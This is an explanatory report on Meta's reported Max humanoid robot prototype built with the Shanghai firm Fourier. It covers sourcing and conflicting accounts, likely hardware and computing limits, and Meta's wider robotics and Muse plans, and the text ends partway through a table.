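# Meta's "Max" humanoid robot prototype and its partnership with Fourier of Shanghai

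## What was reported about Max, and how far is it confirmed?

Max is a humanoid robot prototype that Meta reportedly built in 2026 with Fourier, a robotics company in Shanghai. The Information, a subscription news site on the technology business, first reported on it on October 31, 2026, in *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*. The article cited "people familiar with the initiative", who said the robot was roughly five feet tall and took about three months to build. They also said that a second version was already under way and that the work was part of a push at Meta to develop robots for people's homes.

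Almost everything published about Max comes from one article in The Information. Reuters' *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026), published the same day, repeats the core of the report in one sentence and says in a second that Reuters could not immediately verify it. AsiaOne's *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026) reprinted the same text a day later. Other outlets retold the story in English, Chinese, Japanese and Hungarian with more of The Information's details but very little reporting of their own, so they add hardly any evidence. The exceptions are a few words from Fourier to Chinese journalists, some job advertisements, and a competing account of the deal from people in the Chinese robotics industry.

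### Some basic terms

A humanoid robot is a mobile robot with a roughly human form, usually a head, a torso, two arms and two legs. The usual argument for this shape is that the stairs, door handles and kitchen counters in homes already suit human bodies.

Engineers build a prototype to find out whether a design works. They may make only a few copies, and nobody has to promise that the machine will run for years or be safe around a toddler. A product has to meet those demands at a price buyers will pay, and a company has to manufacture, certify and repair it. A team can therefore finish a prototype in three months and still be years away from a product.

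The retellings of The Information's report leave open whether Max was acting on its own or being teleoperated (controlled by a person at a distance) when Meta showed it to employees. An onlooker at a demonstration cannot easily tell the difference.

An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps for a user, while a simple chatbot only answers questions. Muse is the name of both Meta's family of AI models and the consumer AI agent that runs on them. Like other agents, the Muse agent works through software, and people at Meta reportedly see humanoid robots as a way to give it a body.

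### The sources behind the claims

Most of what has been reported about Max comes from The Information's unnamed sources. They said that the robot was built in three months, weighs about 48 kilograms, and has an Nvidia computer and five-fingered hands. They also said that it had been shown to employees and that work on a second version had started. The Information evidently had more than one source, but it is unclear from other outlets' accounts of its report whether these people worked at Meta, Fourier or somewhere else.

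Some of the reported details are ones that insiders would know. The fullest retelling is *Meta与中企傅利叶合作开发机器人* (2026), published on November 3 by the Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji (快科技). It reports that Li-Chen Miller, Meta's vice president of product for robotics, spent nearly two months at Fourier's Shanghai factory and was directly involved in developing the prototype. Meta could easily deny the claim about Miller's stay if it were false, but no denial seems to have appeared.

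According to 快科技's Chinese-language report, a Meta spokesperson told The Information that Meta faces the same reality as the rest of the industry when it buys components that are hard to obtain in the United States. The spokesperson said the work with Fourier is mainly for internal research and experiments, and that Meta currently has no plan to sell these prototypes.

This reply is the best-supported part of the story because it comes from Meta itself. As relayed, however, it does not address the name Max, the three months, the specifications or the second version, and Meta seems to have given it only to The Information. Meta has been more forthcoming about other robotics news. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026) reports that when Meta bought the robot-software startup Assured Robot Intelligence in May 2026, a spokesperson confirmed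 that the deal had closed and the company described the startup's work.

Fourier has disclosed less than Meta. On November 2 its founder and chief executive, Gu Jie, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that it was not convenient to reply for now. *Meta与中国企业合作开发人形机器人？* (2026), published by 每经网, the website of National Business Daily, reported his answer that morning. The same day, Fourier told the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times that it would share any further updates through official channels. Liu and Tao (2026) reported this response in *Meta’s reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity* and added that Fourier had not formally confirmed the collaboration.

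Neither answer is a denial. If Fourier had never dealt with Meta, Gu could have told reporters so. But a robot maker can also gain from a rumored link to Meta and has little reason to deny it, so Fourier's reticence is only weak evidence that the report is true. The Reuters caveat is weak evidence against the report. Reuters had not confirmed the report itself when it published, but it expressed no particular doubt about it.

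No later confirmation, denial or leak seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The most recent substantial piece appears to be *Meta’s Max brings the ‘Rosie the Robot’ dream closer* (Sandle, 2026), a November 11 commentary on how well a household robot would have to understand the home around it.

### Timeline

The retellings give no date for the start of the build. A table in BigGo ファイナンス's *メタ、中国のフーリエと3カ月で「Max」ヒューマノイドロボットを開発* (2026), from a Japanese-language finance aggregator, puts it about three months before Meta showed the robot to employees in August, which would mean late May. That estimate seems to come from subtracting the three-month build time from the date of the showing, so it holds only if the team finished just beforehand. The true start may have been some weeks earlier.

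Job advertisements slightly support the later part of the timeline. Liu and Tao cite public postings in which Meta sought a robotics supplier development engineer in Shanghai in September and a product design engineer for its Robotics Studio in Shenzhen in October. Meta was hiring for robot hardware in China in the same weeks that, according to The Information's sources, work began on Max 2, the second prototype. As Liu and Tao describe them, the postings do not mention Fourier.

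| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Perhaps late May to late August | Meta and Fourier build Max in about three months | Unnamed sources of The Information for the duration; inference for the dates |
| Late August | Meta shows Max to some employees at an internal robotics summit | The same unnamed sources |
| September | Meta and Fourier begin work on Max 2 | The same unnamed sources |
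| September and October | Meta advertises robot hardware jobs in Shanghai and Shenzhen | Public postings, via Liu and Tao |
| October 31 | The Information publishes its report, with Meta's reply; Reuters repeats the core claims and cannot verify them | The Information; Reuters |
| November 2 | Gu Jie declines to answer Yicai; Fourier tells the Global Times to expect any updates through official channels | Fourier |
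| November 2 | People in the Chinese robotics industry dispute that the two companies developed Max jointly | Unnamed industry sources |

The Reuters story is dated October 31, but some Chinese accounts date the report to Sunday, November 1, probably because of the time difference.

### Conflicts between the retellings

Early reports conflicted on whether Meta had confirmed the collaboration. PCWPlus' *Nem megnyugtató gondolat, hogy Zuckerberg a kínaiakkal csinál humanioid robotokat* (2026), from a Hungarian technology site, reported that Meta had confirmed it. A day later, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝联手中国企业开发人形机器人，傅利叶CEO回应* (2026), from the Chinese portal Phoenix's technology desk, reported that Meta had not yet publicly done so.

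A Meta spokesperson acknowledged the research collaboration with Fourier by explaining its purpose to one news organization. Meta has made no announcement of its own, and Fourier has confirmed nothing. The details of Max come only from unnamed people.

On November 2, TechNode, an English-language site that covers Chinese technology, published *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China’s Fourier* (2026). Two days later, an editor's note in the same site's *Why Meta Turned to China’s Fourier for Its Humanoid Robot* (Lucia, 2026) dropped the "reportedly" and presented the partnership as fact, although neither company seems to have confirmed anything further in between.

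The headline of Chen's (2026) Engadget article, *Meta reportedly built a humanoid robot prototype that can do household chores*, keeps the "reportedly" but overstates what Max can do. Other retellings describe much more modest abilities, with hands that can pick up small things such as little bottles and toys. Meta reportedly wants its robots to do housework eventually.

The retellings also disagree about who called the robot a physical form of Muse. *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身”*, a short November 1 item from the Chinese outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), attributes the description to Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, who reportedly used it inside the company about humanoid robots and the Muse agent. BigGo ファイナンス attributes it to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and describes Muse first as an AI model and later in the same article as an AI agent.

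Bosworth is more likely than Zuckerberg to have made the remark about Muse. The Information's subject tags for its article include Bosworth's name and the phrase "ai agent muse", but not Zuckerberg's name. An aggregator's rewrite is inconsistent about what Muse is, so it is a poor source for who made the remark. Whoever made it, the remark is about what Meta hopes humanoid robots will become, and is not evidence that the Muse agent runs on Max today.

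The claims about selling the robot are mostly compatible. According to The Information's sources, as relayed by 钛媒体, the final aim is a finished consumer product, with no launch date. Meta's reply that it has no plan to sell is about the current prototypes, and few people would expect a company to sell a handful of research machines. TechNode also combines the claims this way, describing the current units as a research step toward a future consumer robot. Meta neither confirmed nor ruled out that later robot in its reply, as relayed. Pal (2026), in *Meta is already working on its second-gen humanoid robot*, judged a household launch to be far off. That is a sensible guess, but the reported facts include no timescale.

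It is less clear who built Max. On the evening of November 2, Phoenix's technology desk published a second article, 凤凰网科技's *傅利叶融资困局* (2026), mainly about Fourier's difficulties in raising money. Several unnamed people in the industry told its reporters that "joint development" was the wrong description. They said Fourier acted as an original design manufacturer (ODM), a firm that designs and makes a device for another company, and supplied Meta with a few sample machines. Fourier had a similar arrangement with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, according to the same people. They said it put its own money into the work to win famous customers and could expect little steady income from it. They denied that there was a large order or a long-term joint project.

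The description of Max as a customized sample partly fits the other reports. 快科技 describes Max as an adaptation of Fourier's three earlier generations of humanoid robot, with different body proportions, a changed head, screen and cameras, and added hands and shoes. A customized sample from an existing manufacturer would look much like that. Miller's stay at the factory fits less well, since a customer who only wants samples would not normally need to send a vice president for two months. The start of Max 2 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the arrangement was a small one-off. Fourier may have supplied the design and Meta's staff may have reworked it on site, which would make each description partly right, but no public evidence shows how the two companies divided the work.

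The Phoenix sources are anonymous, like The Information's, and the article does not explain how close they were to the project. Their account still gives some support to the original report, because they agreed that Fourier had made humanoid prototypes for Meta even though they set out to play down the partnership. The strength of that support depends on whether they knew about the prototypes before October 31 or were reacting to what they had just read.

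## What is known about Max and Max 2 as machines?

Max stands about 1.5 meters tall and weighs about 48 kilograms, roughly the size of a small adult. It has a screen for a face, speakers in its chest, five-fingered hands, and an Nvidia Jetson Thor computer. These details come from The Information's unnamed sources, and Meta and Fourier do not seem to have published any specifications. Pictures in news coverage may not show Max. *Meta bringt seine KI auf zwei Beine* (Hintze, 2026), an article for the German edition of the hardware site Notebookcheck, uses an AI-generated image of a robot with Meta and Muse logos.

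### Body, face and hands

At 1.5 meters tall, Max should be able to work at an ordinary kitchen counter but would probably struggle to reach the upper cupboards. Figure 02, a general-purpose humanoid from the US company Figure AI, is 1.68 meters tall, according to the page *1x neo* on the robot comparison site Humanoid Hub. Low weight matters more in a home than in a factory. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing and can collapse if its motors lose power, and a falling 48-kilogram robot could injure a child nearby.

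Max's face screen can imitate human expressions, but the retellings of The Information's report do not describe which ones. Engineers can change a face on a screen by updating software, while a mechanical face needs many small motors under a flexible skin. Semafor's *Humanizing the machines* counted Fourier among the companies that try to make humanoids look approachable. Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of the Texas robot maker Apptronik, told Semafor that people will not embrace robots they fear. A face can also show that the robot has heard a request or is about to move.

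TechNode reports that the speakers are in Max's chest. They would let Max talk. Robots that talk usually have microphones too, but the secondhand reports do not mention any.

The hands are for picking up small objects. Nobody has reported the details that would show whether they are capable of dexterous manipulation, which means handling things with the fingers, including soft or fragile things. One such detail is the number of degrees of freedom, or independent ways the joints can move. Designers often drive several finger joints with a single motor, so one five-fingered hand may be far more agile than another. Touch sensing also matters, because a grip that suits a plastic bottle can crush a paper cup.

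### The onboard computer

Jetson Thor is Nvidia's family of computers for robots. The central part is a 100-by-87-millimeter module, and Nvidia's January 2026 datasheet describes two versions. The T5000 has 128 gigabytes of memory and draws between 40 and 130 watts, depending on how the robot's engineers configure it. The T4000 has 64 gigabytes and draws between 40 and 70 watts. The reports on Max do not specify the version.

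Nvidia rates the T5000 at up to 2,070 teraflops (trillion arithmetic operations per second) and the T4000 at up to 1,200. These peak figures are for four-bit numbers, which are very coarse, and assume a neural network with many zeros that the chip can skip. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025), a post on Nvidia's developer blog, lists the T5000 without skipping at 1,035 teraflops for four-bit numbers and 517 for eight-bit numbers.

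Memory limits the size of the AI models that a robot can run onboard. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, an adjustable number in a neural network, 128 gigabytes could hold at most 256 billion parameters, with no room for anything else. Large models would also be slow, because a standard language model reads all its parameters to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), and the module's memory delivers 273 gigabytes per second. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it would produce about eight tokens per second (273 ÷ 35) for a single conversation, unless engineers used techniques to speed it up.

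Nvidia's own tests also show that Jetson Thor is much better suited to small models than to the largest ones. Maheshwari reports 12.6 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 150.8 for one with 8 billion, with up to eight requests allowed at once. If Meta wants Max to use a very large Muse model, it will probably have to run that model in a data center and connect the robot to it. The retellings include no information on whether Max currently uses Muse, either on the robot or through a data center.

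A robot still needs to run some of its software on board, because a delay that would go unnoticed in a conversation can make it fall over. Maheshwari divides the software of a humanoid into four layers:

- Hardware abstraction connects the sensors and motors to the rest of the software.
- Real-time control moves the body, and here Maheshwari calls keeping delay to a minimum "absolutely critical".
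- Perception and planning, which includes recognizing objects and working out how to grasp them, can take slightly longer.
- High-level reasoning covers conversation and the planning of complex tasks, and can take longer still.

A robot like Max can send a question to a data center and wait for the answer, but it has to balance using its own computer. A robot that starts to tip behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If most of its weight sits about 0.8 meters above the floor, which is a reasonable guess for a robot of Max's height, its lean doubles about every fifth of a second until something corrects it. A home Wi-Fi connection can easily stall for longer than that.

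The same module can handle both kinds of work. Maheshwari describes a feature that divides the graphics processor into isolated parts so that long reasoning does not take computing power from urgent tasks.

钛媒体 reports that Max has a separate software platform for motion control, a detail that seems to be missing from the other retellings. The platform probably belongs to the real-time layer, which turns an instruction such as "move the hand there" into commands for individual motors. It is unclear who wrote it. If Fourier supplied it along with the body, Meta's engineers could have concentrated on the AI above it, which would help explain how the team finished in three months. If Meta wrote it, the company did more of the difficult engineering than the retellings suggest.

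Alternatively, the computer in Max could be a developer kit, a larger boxed version for engineers who are still experimenting. Maheshwari notes that Nvidia designed the kit so teams could easily tether it to an existing humanoid and start prototyping. That would suit a three-month project, but no report describes how Meta and Fourier installed the computer.

### An illustration of running time

Max's battery capacity is unknown, but figures for NEO, a home humanoid made by 1X that also uses Jetson Thor, show how much the computer's power use could matter. Humanoid Hub lists NEO's battery at 842 watt-hours and its running time at about four hours, so the whole robot draws about 210 watts on average.

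If the computer accounts for 40 of those watts, the lowest setting in Nvidia's datasheet, the motors, sensors and everything else use 170. Running the computer at 130 watts would raise the total to 300 and reduce the battery life to about 2.8 hours. With a T4000 at its maximum of 70 watts, the robot would run for about 3.5 hours.

The four-hour figure may instead already assume a computer drawing 130 watts. The computer would then use more than 60 percent of the battery.

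This is only an illustration, and Max could run for considerably more or less time. A robot uses much more power climbing stairs with a load than standing still, and Max may have a much smaller battery than NEO. The example shows that running larger models on board can substantially shorten a robot's working time.

### The changes planned for Max 2

Liu and Tao, citing The Information's report, list four changes for Max 2: a new torso, better hands, a projector, and extra sensors to help with stairs. Work on Max 2 began only in September, so these are probably still plans. It is unclear from the retellings whether Meta and Fourier have finished a working Max 2.

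The improvement to the hands is the most relevant to housework, because fastening a button or separating two plates takes much more precision than picking up a toy. 钛媒体 describes it as a change to the hands' mechanical structure that should make manipulation more precise. This suggests that Meta found the first hands too clumsy for some tasks and did not expect better software alone to solve the problem.

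Stairs are hard for a two-legged robot because it has to place each foot on a narrow tread and then raise or lower its whole weight on one leg. Cameras in the head can see the staircase ahead, but the robot's arms, or a laundry basket in them, may hide the step directly below. Extra sensors lower on the body could help, although the reports do not give their type or position. 钛媒体 says the sensors will let the robot go up and down stairs, while Liu and Tao say only that they help. If 钛媒体 is right, the first Max may not be able to use stairs, which would confine it to one floor of a house.

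The projector is for showing visual content, according to 钛媒体. A face screen is small and already in use, so a projector would let the robot show a recipe or a video call on a nearby wall if the room is dark enough. Since a projector would not help the robot clean or carry anything, its inclusion suggests that Meta also wants the robot to be an assistant that people talk to and look at.

The reason for the new torso is unclear. A humanoid's torso usually holds the battery and computer and supports the shoulders, so Meta may want more battery capacity, better cooling, or a body that can bend further to pick things up from the floor. The aggregator BigGo ファイナンス describes the first Max's torso as "standard" in a table, but apparently only to contrast it with the redesigned one.

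The same table lists the height, weight and computer of Max 2 as undisclosed. Max 2 could keep Jetson Thor, which would be easiest for engineers who have already written software for that computer, but this is a guess.

None of the reported changes concerns the AI that controls the robot. The Information's sources may have known more about the hardware, and a software team can work on the same problems without waiting for a new robot.

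### Does Max derive from an existing Fourier robot?

Max probably reuses much of Fourier's existing technology, but no report identifies a particular model as its basis. Hintze writes that Max uses Fourier hardware. 快科技 calls it an adaptation of three earlier Fourier generations. Liu and Tao list several of Fourier's robots, including the GR-1, GR-2 and GR-3, but do not connect any of them to Max.

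The three-month build is the best indirect evidence of reuse. Engineers starting from nothing would have to design and test the joints, frame and power system before the robot could stand, and Fourier already had all of these. The GR-3, which Fourier unveiled in August 2025, would be a natural starting point because it is meant for companionship and assisted care, which is closer to Meta's reported aims than factory work is. However, similar aims do not show that Max and the GR-3 share parts.

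A photograph of Max would not necessarily settle the matter. Yicai Global reported from a robot competition in Beijing that humanoids are becoming more alike in hardware (*Falling Costs, Converging Hardware Push Humanoid Robot Race Toward AI*, 2026). Max could resemble a GR-3 because many humanoids now do. A parts list or a close look at the joints would be much better evidence.

### Comparison with 1X NEO, and what remains unreported

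NEO is a useful comparison because it is a consumer home robot and uses a computer from the same family. The table's figures for NEO come from Humanoid Hub.

| Feature | Max | 1X NEO |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Jetson Thor, version not reported | Jetson Thor, up to 2,070 teraflops |
| Hands | Five fingers; degrees of freedom not reported | 22 degrees of freedom per hand |
| Arms and legs | Degrees of freedom not reported | 7 per arm, 6 per leg |
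| Arm payload | Not reported | 8 kg |
| Carrying capacity | Not reported | 25 kg |
| Walking speed | Not reported | 1.4 m/s |
| Battery | Not reported | 842 Wh, about 4 hours |
| Touch sensing | Not reported | Tactile skin over the whole body |

NEO's rating of 2,070 teraflops matches the T5000, so NEO apparently has the more powerful version. Even if Max has the same version, the two robots' abilities could differ greatly. Yicai Global found that as hardware becomes more similar, competition between robot makers is shifting to the AI models that control the machines, and almost nothing is known about the models Meta runs on Max.

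Without a payload figure, it is hard to judge which chores Max could physically perform. A robot with weak arms could pick up little bottles and toys but be unable to lift a basket of wet laundry, which can weigh more than the 8 kilograms listed for NEO's arms.

The cost of Max is also unknown. A leaked figure would be a poor guide to the price of a future product, because much of a prototype's cost is engineering time. A list of parts and their prices would be more informative, especially for the hands and motors.

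The most important gap is that the retellings of the August demonstration do not describe what Max did, and someone may have been teleoperating it. If so, the demonstration showed what the body could do with a skilled operator, but very little about the AI. A human operator can see that a bottle is slipping and adjust the grip, which software controlling the same fingers may fail to do. The report that Max can pick up small objects is therefore evidence about its hands, but does not show whether it can find a toy on the floor and decide where to put it.

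## How did Meta come to build humanoid robots?

Meta's laboratory for long-term AI work, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), had done robotics research for years before Meta set up a team to build humanoids in February 2025. The team belongs to Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses. In May 2026 Meta also bought a startup, Assured Robot Intelligence, and moved the startup's staff to Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the Muse models.

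### Robotics research at FAIR

FAIR released Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, in 2019. In it, a virtual robot can search thousands of rooms for a cup without breaking anything, and researchers can run many copies at once. Habitat began mainly as a tool for teaching robots to navigate. Later versions added objects for the robots to pick up and simulated people for them to work alongside.

A second line of research was touch. In 2020 FAIR published the design of DIGIT, a sensor small enough for a robot's fingertip. A tiny camera behind a soft gel pad films the pad as it deforms against an object, producing images that a neural network can learn from. DIGIT's successor, Digit 360 (2024), added other signals such as vibration and heat.

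FAIR also worked on world models, neural networks that predict what will happen next in a scene. It trained V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video. It then trained the model on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms so that it could learn how an arm's movements change the camera's view. To choose a movement, the system predicts the results of many candidates and picks the one whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. It repeats this process after each small movement.

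Outside researchers have also used Meta's vision models in robots. Meta's July 2026 blog post *Reimagining Independence* describes the University of Pittsburgh's use of two of them in assistive robotics: SAM, which outlines objects in an image, and DINO, which learns visual features from unlabeled pictures.

### The humanoid team and Metabot

Meta told employees about the new humanoid team on February 14, 2025. According to *Meta plans major investment into AI-powered humanoid robots* (2025), Bloomberg reporting carried by The Edge Malaysia, the team's leader was Marc Whitten, who had just resigned as chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving division. Whitten was to report to Bosworth, the chief technology officer, and could hire about 100 engineers that year. The article describes FAIR as having explored robotics "for months", although Habitat was more than five years old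 by then.

Robots can use some of the same technology as Meta's headsets. A headset has to track its position in a room and the wearer's hands, using a small computer and little power. Bosworth's memo to employees named hand tracking, low-bandwidth computing and always-on sensors as technologies that Meta could reuse. Executives also hoped that data from headsets and glasses would speed up robot development. The Decoder's *Meta joins the race to build humanoid robots* traces Meta's collection of such data for AI training back to at least 2022, when it released a first dataset from Project Aria, its research glasses.

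The team was to start with household chores. Meta's executives thought homes were in one respect harder for machines to handle than roads, because streets are fairly standardized and every home has a different layout. They also planned safety tools for dangers such as a hand getting caught in a robot's joint or a robot running out of power halfway through a task.

The memo tied the robots to Meta's language models from the beginning. The Financial Express' *Meta plans investments into AI-driven humanoid robots* (2025), a Reuters story, quotes the memo's aim of building consumer humanoids "with a goal of maximizing Llama's platform capabilities". Llama was then Meta's main family of language models, and outside developers could download it. In April 2026, Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first language model, Muse Spark, which is proprietary. The reported idea of a robot as a body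 for Muse therefore adapts Meta's earlier plan for Llama.

At first Meta did not intend to sell a robot under its own name, though it left the possibility open. The Edge Malaysia reports that Meta planned to build some hardware itself, buy standard components and work with existing manufacturers as soon as it could. It had already talked to Figure AI and Unitree, a Chinese robot maker. Max reportedly has an Nvidia computer and a body from an established company, so the partnership with Fourier seems to continue this 2025 strategy.

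By September 2025 Meta was building a humanoid called Metabot internally. Heath (2025) reports in *Humanoid robots are Meta's next 'AR-size bet'* that Bosworth started the research effort that year at Mark Zuckerberg's direction. Bosworth compared its scale to Meta's bet on augmented reality, on which the company has spent billions of dollars.

Bosworth was proudest of the people Meta had recruited. They included Sangbae Kim, a roboticist from MIT, and Jinsong Yu, who had designed the software for Meta's Orion glasses prototype and was about to retire. Kim became known for the MIT Cheetah, a running robot with unusually good motors, so Meta was clearly investing in hardware as well as software.

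It is unclear whether Max was developed from Metabot, and the retellings of The Information's report do not seem to connect the two. Metabot may have been a separate machine or a name for whatever humanoid the team was working on.

How Meta has organized the work is also slightly unclear. Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026) describes Meta Robotics Studio as a team Meta launched in 2025 to work on the underlying technology of humanoids. The studio is probably the Reality Labs team under another name, or a part of it. According to Liu and Tao, the studio's job advertisement in Shenzhen covers everything from early design to mass production. A company that wanted only a few research machines would have little need for mass production, but one advertisement is weak evidence of a plan to manufacture.

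### Is software the bottleneck?

Bosworth accepted in the interview that robot hardware is hard, but told Heath that "the bottleneck is the software". He picked up Heath's glass of water to show why. Robots can stand, run and do a flip because the ground is very stable, he said, but a robot reaching for the glass would probably crush it or spill the water.

The physics mostly supports him. A robot doing a backflip touches only the floor, which is flat and doesn't move. Engineers can simulate the flip millions of times, slightly varying the robot's weight and the floor's friction so that the learned movement tolerates errors.

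How a glass moves when touched depends on its weight, shape and slipperiness, which the robot has to estimate. The force on a finger is zero until it meets the glass and then rises steeply, and the surfaces either stick or slide, so a tiny error in a simulator can change the outcome from a secure grip to a broken glass. The hand also often blocks the camera's view at the moment of contact.

A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose two fingertips press on opposite sides of a glass with a force *N* each. Friction can support at most *μN* on each side, where *μ* (the friction coefficient) measures how well the surfaces grip. To hold a glass of mass *m* against gravity *g*, the robot needs

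2*μN* ≥ *mg*, or *N* ≥ *mg*/(2*μ*).

To hold a half-kilogram glass of water with a *μ* of 0.5, each finger must press with about 5 newtons. If the glass is wet and *μ* falls to 0.2, each finger must press with about 12 newtons, which would not damage a thick tumbler but could crumple a paper cup. The robot cannot see *μ*, so it has to infer it from experience or detect the first signs of slipping.

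Brad Porter, a former Amazon vice president who runs the robot company Cobot, described a similar difficulty in an interview with Heater (2025), in *Physical AI, Play, and the Path Beyond Humanoids*, using washing dishes as his example. A dry sponge feels different from a wet one, and every bottle of detergent has a slightly different lid. Porter said engineers can train a robot to make a particular movement, but washing dishes takes physical problem solving.

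The case for better hardware is that softer fingertips make a robot's grip easier for software to control. Suppose the robot is holding the same glass and closes its fingers one millimeter too far. If the fingertips and glass together act like a stiff spring that pushes back with 10 newtons per millimeter, the robot presses 10 newtons too hard, twice the force it needed for the dry glass. With soft fingertips at one newton per millimeter, the same mistake adds only one newton.

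Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, made a broader objection in a September 2025 essay. He argued that today's humanoids will not become dexterous by learning from video, because human dexterity depends on a very rich sense of touch, which video does not record. If he is right, companies are collecting large amounts of the wrong data.

One of Bosworth's own examples partly supports Brooks. Bosworth told Heath that the "sensor loop doesn't exist" for a robot to fish a set of keys gently out of a jeans pocket, and that Meta would therefore have to build the dataset. Cameras are of little use inside a pocket, so Meta needs fingers with touch sensors to collect that data. Solving this software problem therefore depends on better hardware, which FAIR tried to provide with its touch sensors.

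Companies also disagree about how complex a hand needs to be. Bosworth doubted that a robot needs 23 degrees of freedom in its hand and said that two thumbs would do. In Koetsier's *Neo humanoid robot*, 1X's head of product and design presents NEO's new hands, which have 22 powered degrees of freedom, as a breakthrough. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but Max's five-fingered hands and the improvements planned for Max 2 suggest that Meta has also moved toward more complex hands.

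Teleoperation offers a rough test of whether hardware or software is the larger obstacle. If a skilled person can do a chore through the robot, the body is good enough and the software is what's missing. If the person fails, the problem may be the robot's hands or the controls, since many operators cannot feel what the robot is touching. Nobody has published such a test with Max. Bosworth is probably right that software is the larger obstacle for simple chores with sturdy objects, but his argument is much weaker for tasks a robot has to do by feel, such as handling pockets and buttons.

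### The plan to license the software

If software is the scarce part, as Bosworth argues, Meta can leave most of the manufacturing to others. "I don't care about us being the hardware manufacturers," he told Heath. Meta would offer its software to any company whose robot met Meta's specifications, much as Google supplies Android to phone makers. Engadget's *Meta wants to become the Android of robotics* treats supplying software as the real goal and Metabot as secondary.

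The comparison with Android is imperfect because robots vary more than phones do. Phones differ in size and speed, but app developers can assume that every phone has a touchscreen. Robots have arms of different lengths, hands with different joints and cameras in different places, and a neural network trained to control one robot often performs badly on another. Meta's specifications would therefore have to cover far more than a phone's do. Yicai Global observed that humanoid hardware is becoming more similar, which would help because the software would have fewer kinds of body to handle.

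Robot makers would also have to want a license from Meta. The Decoder notes that Figure AI, one of the companies Meta talked to in early 2025, had just ended a partnership with OpenAI and called large language models a commodity. Such a company would have little reason to pay for another chatbot, though it might still license a model that controls hands well, which would be much rarer. No robot maker appears to have announced a license from Meta.

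Even if Meta's goal is licensing, it has to build its own robots to test the software and collect data. Bosworth told Heath that he could see how Tesla gets enough driving data from its cars but not how it would get the equivalent for its Optimus robots. People buy cars because they are already useful, so Tesla can learn from the driving, but few people would buy a robot that cannot yet do anything. Meta has the same problem, although it already sells glasses with cameras.

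### What Assured Robot Intelligence brought

Assured Robot Intelligence built AI models for robots, with a team mainly in San Diego and New York. According to Quartz, Meta expects it to contribute to model architecture, robot control and self-learning for whole-body humanoids. Its founders were Xiaolong Wang, a former Nvidia researcher, and Lerrel Pinto, who had co-founded Fauna Robotics and left in 2025. Amazon bought Fauna in March 2026 for its own humanoid program.

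Bloomberg Government quotes a Meta statement describing the startup's work as enabling robots to "understand, predict and adapt to human behaviors". This means a robot should anticipate the people around it, for example by stepping aside before someone carrying a hot pan reaches the sink. The statement does not mention robots learning by copying how people do things, which both founders had worked on as academics.

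Most robot training data has come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and motor commands. The recording includes the kind of commands the robot must later produce by itself, for the same body. But each hour of data takes an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time, usually in a laboratory.

Learning from people doesn't require a robot during recording. Someone does the chore as usual while wearing a camera or holding a tool shaped like a robot's gripper. For a 2023 project, Pinto's group at New York University attached an iPhone to a cheap reacher-grabber, the kind used to pick up litter, and recorded about 13 hours of chores in 22 New York homes.

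Camera glasses could collect data much faster than teleoperated robots. A hundred teleoperated robots working eight hours a day for 250 days would produce 200,000 hours of data in a year. If a million people each agreed to record ten minutes of housework with their glasses, they would produce about 167,000 hours in a day. This is only an illustration, but it shows why a company that sells camera glasses would be interested.

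Human recordings are harder to use, however. Software first has to work out the position of every finger from the video, and Meta's experience with hand tracking helps with this. It then has to translate the movement to a robot hand with different proportions and fewer joints. The video does not show how hard the person squeezed, so the robot still needs some practice with its own body. A sensible approach is to use human video to cover a variety of homes and objects, and a smaller amount of robot data to teach control.

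Self-learning, the last item on Meta's list, means that a robot improves through its own attempts. Pinto worked on this as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, where a robot arm tried to grasp objects about 50,000 times over 700 hours and learned from its successes and failures. No human had to label the results, because the robot could detect whether it was holding anything. A chore such as folding a shirt is harder to check automatically, because success is partly a matter of judgment.

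How much of this work went into Max is unknown, but its influence on the first prototype was probably small. The purchase closed on May 1, 2026, perhaps only weeks before the build began, and the team joined a different part of Meta from the one that makes the hardware.

### What would it mean for Max to be a body for Muse?

TechRadar's *Meta's rumored humanoid robot is another AI services Trojan horse* quotes The Information describing the idea as "a physical embodiment of Muse". This could mean either that the robot would give the Muse agent a voice, a face and a way to request physical actions, or that a Muse model would control the limbs directly.

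The first would be a fairly small step. The agent already sends emails, shops and books travel, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Meta Muse is People* (Siegler, 2026). It does this by calling on other software, and it could call on a robot in the same way. *Meta says Muse could expand to watches, home devices* (Horne, 2026) reports that Bosworth wants people to use the same agent on a whole "constellation" of devices, and Meta staff have already loaded Muse onto Portals, the company's discontinued home screens. A robot that only talked would differ from a Portal mainly in being able to walk.

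A language-based agent needs other software to control a robot's movements. If someone asks it to clear the table, the agent can decide which things are dishes, remember that the blue bowl is fragile, and ask whether anyone is still eating. It can also turn the request into a list of steps, such as "pick up the nearest cup", but it would be too slow to control the fingers as they close around that cup. At the eight tokens per second estimated earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, a 20-token instruction takes 2.5 seconds to generate, while a glass that slips off a kitchen counter reaches the floor in less than half a second.

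The usual solution is to divide the work by speed, much as Maheshwari's software layers do:

| Part of clearing a table | Suitable software | Typical pace |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request, choosing the order, asking questions | A language-based agent such as Muse | Seconds per decision |
| Reaching for a particular cup and grasping it | A robot foundation model: a large neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements | A few to several dozen adjustments per second |
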